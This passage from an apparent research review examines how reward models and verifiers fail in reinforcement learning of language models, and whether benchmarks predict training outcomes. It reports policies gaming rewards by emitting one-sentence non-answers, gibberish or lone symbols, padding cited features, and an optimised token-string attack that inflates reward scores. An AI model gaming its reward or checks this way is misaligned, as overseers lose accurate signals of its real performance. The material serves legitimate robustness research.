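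Planted flaws only partly resemble the flaws that policies learn in training. A policy could plausibly learn to drop caveats or invent authorities, since both make an answer sound more certain. Keeping the two answers equally long helps isolate a flaw, but it excludes the padding that training often produces. A fluent answer with one planted error also looks nothing like the gibberish and empty phrases that policies produced in some of the training runs described below.

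*HARVE* also edits a reward model's final layer to make it less sensitive to the planted flaws. This raised accuracy on the targeted subcategories by 21 points on average. Nobody trained a policy on the edited reward models, so the effect on training is unknown.

### Searching with an algorithm, then with a policy

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models using edited solutions, an automated search and training runs. In the first test, rewording a solution changed its average score by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure, the two 7-billion-parameter models they tested had almost no bias towards particular wording.

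The automated search used the reward models' internal parameters to find strings of tokens that raised the scores of eight flawed solutions. Tiwari and colleagues then added the strings to eight new flawed solutions.

| Reward model | Average score before | After adding 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.29 | 0.25 |

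The Qwen model resisted this attack completely, but it failed when used to train a policy. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, with the reward model's score as the only reward. Within 100 steps, the policy was receiving the maximum score of 1.0, but its accuracy had dropped to zero. Its entire answer to every problem was one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

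The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step. The policy could leave out flawed steps, which the string search had to keep. One of the earlier edits had provided some evidence of this weakness. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's scores by only 0.07 on average, so they evidently depended little on whether a response addressed the question.

Training against the smaller Skywork model raised the policy's score from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The starting policy's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's averaged 0.641. Rewording lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can hardly reflect better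 mathematics when so few answers were correct.

This seems to conflict with the first test, in which rewording hardly mattered. That test used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and the training run used the 1.5-billion one, so the smaller model may be more sensitive to wording. Or the bias may appear only after training has pushed responses towards wording that the reward model scores highly. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

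The training test was also unusually harsh because the policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so it had little chance of earning reward through correct solutions. The result shows that both reward models have exploits that ordinary reinforcement learning can find. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to a policy that could already solve a fair share of its problems.

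### A more accurate checker that failed in training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied language models that judge whether a response is correct by comparing it with the known answer. In their main setup, a rule-based program judged each response first. The model then judged only the responses the program had rejected, to recover correct answers in unfamiliar formats.

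They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter checker for this job, which improved its performance on fixed data. Its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) rose from 68% to 73%, and its recall (the share of right answers it accepts) rose from 49% to 62%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each version of the checker. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training problems as an independent standard.

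With the fine-tuned checker, the reward surged after about 450 training iterations, while the marks GPT-4o gave fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct. The best checkpoint from this run averaged only 55.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with the rule-based program alone. With the original checker, which looked worse on fixed data, the policy reached 57.3% and showed no sign of hacking.

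Huang and colleagues turned these discoveries into a fixed test. They wrote 13 types of deceptive answer, including symbols and gibberish, and paired them with 471 problems. The table gives the share of deceptive answers that each checker accepted.

| Checker | Precision / recall | Lone symbols | Gibberish | Persuasive openings | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B | 68% / 49% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | No |
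| Fine-tuned 1.5B | 73% / 62% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 90% / 78% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | No |

The test clearly separates xVerify from the other two, and training confirmed the difference. xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout. xVerify gives a verdict directly, whereas the other two write out their reasoning first, which Huang and colleagues suggest makes them easier for a deceptive answer to influence. Ordinary accuracy would have favored another checker, general-verifier, which matched xVerify's precision and beat its recall but accepted 22% of the persuasive openings.

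The test is much less useful for distinguishing the original checker from the fine-tuned one. The original accepted gibberish twice as often, yet only the fine-tuned version failed in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit the original. But both runs started from the same policy, so weakness cannot be the whole explanation. Chance and the order in which the policy tried responses may also have played a part.

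### Training with an exact score for every response

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the exact true reward of every response. Access rules allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the policy model has to explain a decision by citing the features that led to it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every smallest set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features.

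The true reward combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to any such set, with recall $R$, the largest share of one such set that the response cites:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The program subtracts penalties for a wrong decision or too many words. Suppose three features determine a decision. A response scores 1 if it cites exactly those three and 0.8 if it cites only two of them. A response that cites eight features, including the right three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

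Arunkumar and colleagues then created seven kinds of faulty verifier. One checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to settle the decision. It gives full marks for citing all eight features and lower marks for citing two of the three correct features, even though the second response is better. Before training, they measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two responses higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each verifier for 150 steps. The policy's true reward started at 0.731. Where two values appear, they come from two runs.

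| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 | Improvement |
| Confuses similar features | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 | Improvement |
| Language model as judge | 0.09 | 0.865 | Improvement |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.821 | Improvement |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 | Decline, with low scores |
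| Misreads 30% at random | 0.31 | 0.641 | Decline, with low scores |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.714 | Almost no learning |
| Checks only recall | 0.13 | 0.692 | Hacking by padding |
| Checks only sufficiency | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacking by padding |

Only the last two verifiers led to reward hacking. Neither accounts for precision, and in both cases the policy learned to cite more features. In one sufficiency run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. On new tasks, a policy from the other run received a reward of 0.940 from its verifier, but its true reward was 0.667. Its responses had slightly fewer words than before, so a test for length bias would have missed the padding.

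Unlike the others, the two hacked verifiers overrated a kind of bad response that the policy could easily produce. Selection error alone would not have identified them. The verifier that checked only the decision ranked explanations no better than chance, but it gave nearly every response the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The verifier that misread 30% of features lowered the true reward as much as the sufficiency verifier did, but its scores stayed below the true reward, so they gave no false impression of success.

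Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true reward lost relative to training with the exact verifier, as

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that produced an update. The factor $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate responses on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. They fitted the formula after the runs. When they repeated the experiment with different software, the factors were 0.57 and 0.18, so the formula cannot forecast the size of the damage. The larger factor for overrating did recur.

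The hacking also recurred, but it was milder. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounts for the difference. With a different policy, Phi-3.5-mini, the damage was negligible until they gave the policy more preparatory training, so the policy's weakness had hidden the verifier's fault.

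An exact score can also reward exploits, depending on how it is defined. On access rules from real software, the policy that had learned to pad had the highest $F_1$, although its precision tied for the lowest.

### Verifiers that the policy never trained on

Most tasks have no program that can score every response exactly. The problem is acute in robotics, where checking whether a robot did its job can require a physical trial. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, proposes scoring a trained policy with a panel of verifiers not used in its training. At each checkpoint, testers would take the attempts that the training verifier accepted and report the share that the panel rejects.

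They also propose a ratio that estimates how much of a gain is real:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

The ratio is the change in the panel's score between the first and last checkpoints divided by the change in the training verifier's score. If the verifier's score rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the panel's from 0.4 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, so a fifth of the gain also appears in the panel's score. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both changes as well, because the ratio is unstable when the change in the verifier's score is small. They found no robotics study that had made such a measurement, although Mahmoud and colleagues' three-model panel for medical answers worked similarly.

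The panel may share the training verifier's flaws. If a policy learned to pad its explanations under the sufficiency verifier of Arunkumar and colleagues, a panel that checked only recall would confirm the gain, because citing nearly everything also gives nearly perfect recall. Panel members should therefore judge in different ways, and having different developers does not guarantee that.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

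The tests differ in what they need and what they can miss.

| Test | Requires | Repeatability | Exploits it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | One score per response | Exact | Those too rare to appear in the sample |
| Edited responses | One score per response | Exact | Those that nobody thought to include |
| Automated search | The reward model's parameters and many optimisation steps | Depends on settings and starting point | Those outside the changes it may make |
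| Training run | Repeated scoring and a policy to train | Varies with policy, method and chance | Those that the policy did not reach |

Training at a small scale can take little compute. Each run by Arunkumar and colleagues took about 75 minutes on a laptop, and their main set took about 30 hours. That is practical for research but slow for comparing a hundred reward models, and larger policies need far more compute.

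A successful search proves that a weakness exists because it turns up a bad response with a high score, but a failed search shows only that one search did not find an exploit. The Qwen reward model passed the string search and then failed in training. Huang and colleagues' original checker had a clean training run even though it accepted about a fifth of the gibberish answers. Repeating a clean run adds confidence only slowly. If a policy would exploit a reward model in half of all runs, three runs in a row would still be clean one time in eight.

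Failures also need careful interpretation. A training run can go wrong because of the training method, so it needs a comparison run with the true reward. In an early version of Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, which didn't limit the size of updates, one run with the exact verifier fell to a true reward of 0.401. A reward model with a proven exploit may also still be useful, as the original checker was when it produced the better policy.

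Once a search has found an exploit, testers can add it to a fixed set and easily check other reward models for it, as Huang and colleagues did with symbols and gibberish. Such a set is most informative about exploits that reward models share, but many exploits are specific to one model. Under the same training method, for example, the Skywork reward model encouraged elaborate but wrong solutions, while the Qwen one encouraged responses with no solution at all.

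## Whether benchmark scores predict the results of training

For a developer choosing between reward models, a benchmark succeeds if the reward models it scores higher also produce better policies in training. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation across reward models, which is 1 if benchmark scores and training results agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Training is expensive, so most studies include few reward models, and their correlations are very uncertain. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95.

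### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested PPE's predictions against the votes of real users. They took nine popular reward models, most of which scored well on RewardBench, and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Most of the 8,000 training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. DPO then used the response that the reward model scored highest as the preferred one and a randomly chosen response as the dispreferred one.

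Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes between the trained policies and some untrained models, without knowing which was which. The table compares the resulting scores with the reward models' pairwise accuracy on PPE's five correctness tests.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Accuracy on weakest test | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 59% | 1216 |
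| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 55% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 44% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 55% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 54% | 1189 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 52% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 53% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 57% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 49% | 1172 |

Arena scores work like chess ratings, and a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the bottom four policies are indistinguishable from the untrained one.

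Accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted the Arena scores, and the highest correlation that Frick and colleagues report for their main comparison is 0.77. On the correctness tests, average accuracy and the area under the ROC curve predicted the results better than the measures meant to reveal overoptimisation, such as the end score. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, perhaps partly because the reward models had all done well on RewardBench and their scores varied little.

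The figure of 0.77 is probably somewhat inflated, because Frick and colleagues compared more than 70 combinations of measure and category. The benchmark's human votes came from the same website as the votes on the trained policies. If visitors like heavily formatted answers, a reward model that scores such answers highly will do well on both, and a policy that has learned to over-format will count as a success. Correcting the Arena scores for style slightly lowered the correlations for human votes and left those for correctness unchanged.

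A single reward model can also change the correlation substantially. In the table, the correlation between average correctness accuracy and the Arena score is 0.66, but it falls to 0.44 without Athene-RM-70B, which ranks first on both.

### Is one weak category enough?

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted its policy's Arena score better than its average score did. They divided the human votes into six categories, such as coding and hard prompts, and put the scores in each category on a common scale. Giving most weight to each reward model's lowest scores raised the correlation to as much as 0.80.

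Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. Suppose one reward model is 65% accurate in all six categories, and another is 72% accurate in five and 30% accurate in the sixth. Both average 65%, but training with the second would usually make a policy's answers worse in the sixth category. Updates from that category could also affect the policy's other answers, because they all depend on the same parameters. Gehrmann cites their result in support of leaderboards designed to find shortcomings instead of averaging scores.

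The argument is plausible, but with nine reward models, an increase from 0.77 to 0.80 is far too small to support it. The correctness tests are evidence against it. If we put the five tests on a common scale, the weakest score correlates with the Arena score at about 0.3, compared with about 0.55 for the average.

The reward model InternLM2-20B ranked third in average accuracy and second when models were compared on their weakest tests, but the policy trained with it scored slightly below the untrained one. InternLM2-7B ranked programs worse than chance, but the policy trained with it came third. A weakness in judging programs may matter little if most voters ask about other things.

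This experiment is also a weak test of reward hacking because DPO is *off-policy* here, meaning the policy learns from responses written before training. The reward models scored only ordinary responses from the untrained policy, so an exploit that first appears after hundreds of updates could not affect the result. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may lead to more overoptimisation and may require different qualities in a reward model.

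### Good predictions for selection, poor ones for PPO

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 with both best-of-16 selection and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and most items have one right answer among four. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that reward models have trained on them, or that the benchmark predicts results only because it shares questions with the tests used to measure those results.

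In the selection experiment, 113 reward models each chose from 16 responses per question by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly released model without preference training. The questions came from seven existing tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on these tests (95% interval 0.82 to 0.91). The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Malik and colleagues also deliberately used a fairly weak model to generate the responses, because stronger ones gave so many right answers that the choice of reward model made less difference.

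They then trained the same policy with PPO on each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests. Before this training, the policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same origin, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
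| Same origin, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different origin | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differed by 19 points and PPO results by only 1.2. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a slightly better policy than several that scored far higher. RewardBench 2 can identify very bad reward models, but its scores did not predict which of the adequate ones would produce better policies.

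The correlation is 0.72 across all 17 reward models but −0.72 without the three that Malik and colleagues deliberately spoiled with reversed preferences, so it depends heavily on which models the experiment includes. PPE's correctness scores have the same problem, since the three reward models of different origin also score highest on them.

### Why a shared origin might matter

All the reward models in the table, even those of "different origin" in the last row, descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Those in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version, whereas the others started from versions of Tulu 3, as the policy did. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. But the last row includes only three reward models, all built on one chat model, which is too little evidence to tell how general the effect is.

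One possible cause is that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built on, or from its close relatives. Malik and colleagues found this preference in a separate test with 977 prompts and responses from eight models, but they do not show that it caused the PPO results.

Poor judgement of the policy's starting responses is an unlikely cause, because the same three reward models were the best of the 17 at selecting from them. The problem is probably in how PPO uses the scores or in the new responses it produces. The policy might have found exploits in the reward models. Or the reward models might give the policy's likely responses nearly equal scores, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* and other work on policy gradient suggest would slow training. The final scores of 54.5–56.4 fit either explanation, because a policy that had barely learned would also score close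 to 54.1.

Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint from several runs with each reward model. A policy that reached a score of 60 and then collapsed would count the same as one that stayed at 60, so the table measures how much a reward model can help but gives little information about how long it resists hacking.

One paper advises developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model (its training data and settings) to a model related to their own policy, instead of using the finished reward model. Its results support this advice for PPO, but the finished models worked well for selecting among responses.

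### Equal accuracy, unequal outcomes

Wen and colleagues had found a similar difference between selection and PPO in 2024, in a more controlled setting. Using their ten reward models with different amounts of label noise, one of which always stood in for the true reward, they measured the outcome as

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward from optimising the proxy}}{\text{gain in true reward from optimising the true reward}}$$

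Both training runs use the same settings, so this is the share of the available gain achieved by training with the proxy. If the starting policy has a true value of 2, and training raises it to 6 with the true reward and to 5 with the proxy, the share is 0.75.

Accuracy on RewardBench items had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. But reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Accuracy in one category was also a poor guide to PPO results in the same category. For mathematics, the rank correlation was 0.61 with selection and only 0.15 with PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others. This makes it harder to predict the damage from a weak category.

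Wen and colleagues also worked out when accuracy would be enough. In the regressional Goodhart case, where true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, their equations simplify to

$$\text{share of proxy gain that is real} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, not a policy. An accuracy of 75% means that half of any gain in proxy reward is real, and 90% means that about nine-tenths is. Two reward models with equal accuracy would be equally useful. In the experiments, some reward models departed clearly from this relationship, and some pairs with similar accuracy overoptimised to very different degrees. Their errors therefore cannot have been only random noise of this kind.

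Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied generative reward models, which write out reasons before choosing between two responses. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B bad reasons | RRM-32B bad reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
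| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

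The last two columns suggest a reason. They give the share of correct choices for which another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged that the reward model's stated reasons did not match a reference explanation. For example, a reward model might correctly choose a sympathetic answer but give the answer's bullet points as the reason. If the bullet points actually caused the choice, a policy could earn reward by adding them to unsympathetic answers.

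Lai and colleagues then compared two measures across their reward models. Ordinary accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average results. A stricter measure, which counted a choice only if the reasons were also right, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96.

That comparison exaggerates the stricter measure's advantage, though the measure still looks promising. Lai and colleagues list policy results for six reward models, not including RRM-32B. Across those six, ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlates with the results at 0.81, and the stricter measure at 0.90. One collapsed run probably accounts for most of the difference. Two of the six reward models were also trained specifically to give reasons that matched Gemini's, and stated reasons may not be what determined a choice. The measure cannot be applied to reward models that output only a number.

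Best-of-n selection results can also miss failures that appear in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three reward models performed alike in best-of-n selection but not under PPO. Both methods used the same policy, 500 test prompts and gold reward model, so differences in the test prompts or in the standard of quality cannot explain the result.

### Six reward models and a correlation of 0.37

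*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions has a list of points that matter to the person who asked it. The better response addresses those points, while the worse one avoids them but is otherwise accurate and relevant.

The benchmark's validation used six reward models to select from 16 responses and to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with PPO. A larger language model scored the results from 0 to 1 against each user's list. The table shows averages across three subject areas.

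| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | – | 0.136 |

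The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues describe this as strong, and the PPO figure is higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 found with two earlier sets of personal preferences. But a random ordering of six reward models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The result also depends on one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, which was by far the least accurate but gave the second-best policy. Without it, the correlation for PPO would be 0.90.

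Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are statistically robust because they measured each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of questions per subject. Using that many questions makes the accuracy figures precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing few reward models or from chance differences between training runs. Those differences could be large, because the runs had no KL penalty and some results were extreme. With the largest Skywork model, for example, the score after PPO was 0.361 on lifestyle questions and 0.022 on questions about society.

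InternLM2-20B did badly and InternLM2-7B did well in both this experiment and PPE's, although the two experiments used different policies, training methods and judges. This suggests a lasting difference between the two reward models that PPE's correctness tests do not capture. InternLM2-1.8B was among the best for training in this experiment, but in the experiment by Shang and colleagues it gave the worst result of 13 reward models for three of four policies.

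### Four explanations for weak predictions

The simplest explanation is that the studies tested too few reward models, which makes both high and low correlations hard to trust. Removing one reward model changed the correlation from 0.66 to 0.44 in PPE's experiment and from 0.37 to 0.90 in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would need roughly 70 reward models to estimate a correlation of 0.77 to within about 0.1. But small samples can't be the whole explanation, because they would affect selection and PPO equally, and Malik and colleagues found that the same reward models could be the best for selection and among the worst for PPO.

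Benchmark scores may also fail to predict training results because every adequate reward model leads to nearly the same policy, leaving no real ranking to predict. This explanation fits the nine reward models whose PPO results differed by 1.2 points. It does not fit PPE's experiment, where the Arena scores differed by several times their margin of error, or the collapse that Lai and colleagues observed.

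The PPO runs of Malik and colleagues provide good evidence that a mismatch between reward model and policy affects the results of training. A single score per reward model cannot capture this effect, because it depends on both the reward model and the policy. A benchmark could still be useful if developers compared only reward models related to their policy.

Benchmarks may miss reward hacking because they contain only ordinary responses, which is the most serious possibility for a test of robustness. The clearest case is the reward model RRM-32B, which gave rising scores while the policy deteriorated. Gehrmann suggests a related gap in that benchmarks rarely check calibration, or whether the size of a score difference reflects the size of the difference in quality. PPO uses those sizes in every update, whereas selecting the highest-scoring response requires only the ranking.

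### An experiment that could separate them

A suitable experiment would draw policies and reward models from the same set of at least three model families and train each policy with each reward model. The tasks would have answer keys, so a check against the key could grade every response without the reward models' biases. Researchers would repeat each run several times and add a comparison run that uses this check as the reward. They would record the reward model's score and the share of correct answers throughout training, not only at the best checkpoint. They would also use each reward model for best-of-n selection among responses from the same starting policies.

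The four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too few reward models | Correlations from small random subsets vary widely, but the correlation across all reward models is high |
| Flat outcomes | Repeats with one reward model differ about as much as runs with different reward models |
| Mismatch with the policy | Benchmark scores predict results within a family, but the order of reward models changes with the policy |
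| Missed hacking | Benchmark scores predict early results but not late ones, and the reward keeps rising as right answers become rarer |

More than one explanation may be true, including that the benchmark lacks the responses that training produces. To test this one directly, researchers could collect responses from late in one training run, mark them with the check and measure how well the reward model ranks them. They would then repeat the run from the start. If accuracy on the late responses predicts the outcome of the repeat runs, and accuracy on ordinary responses does not, the lack of such responses is the benchmark's main fault.

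Researchers who have saved their checkpoints could test part of this without new training. Comparing the best checkpoint of each PPO run with the final one would show whether reward models that lead to similar peak performance differ in how much performance falls afterwards.
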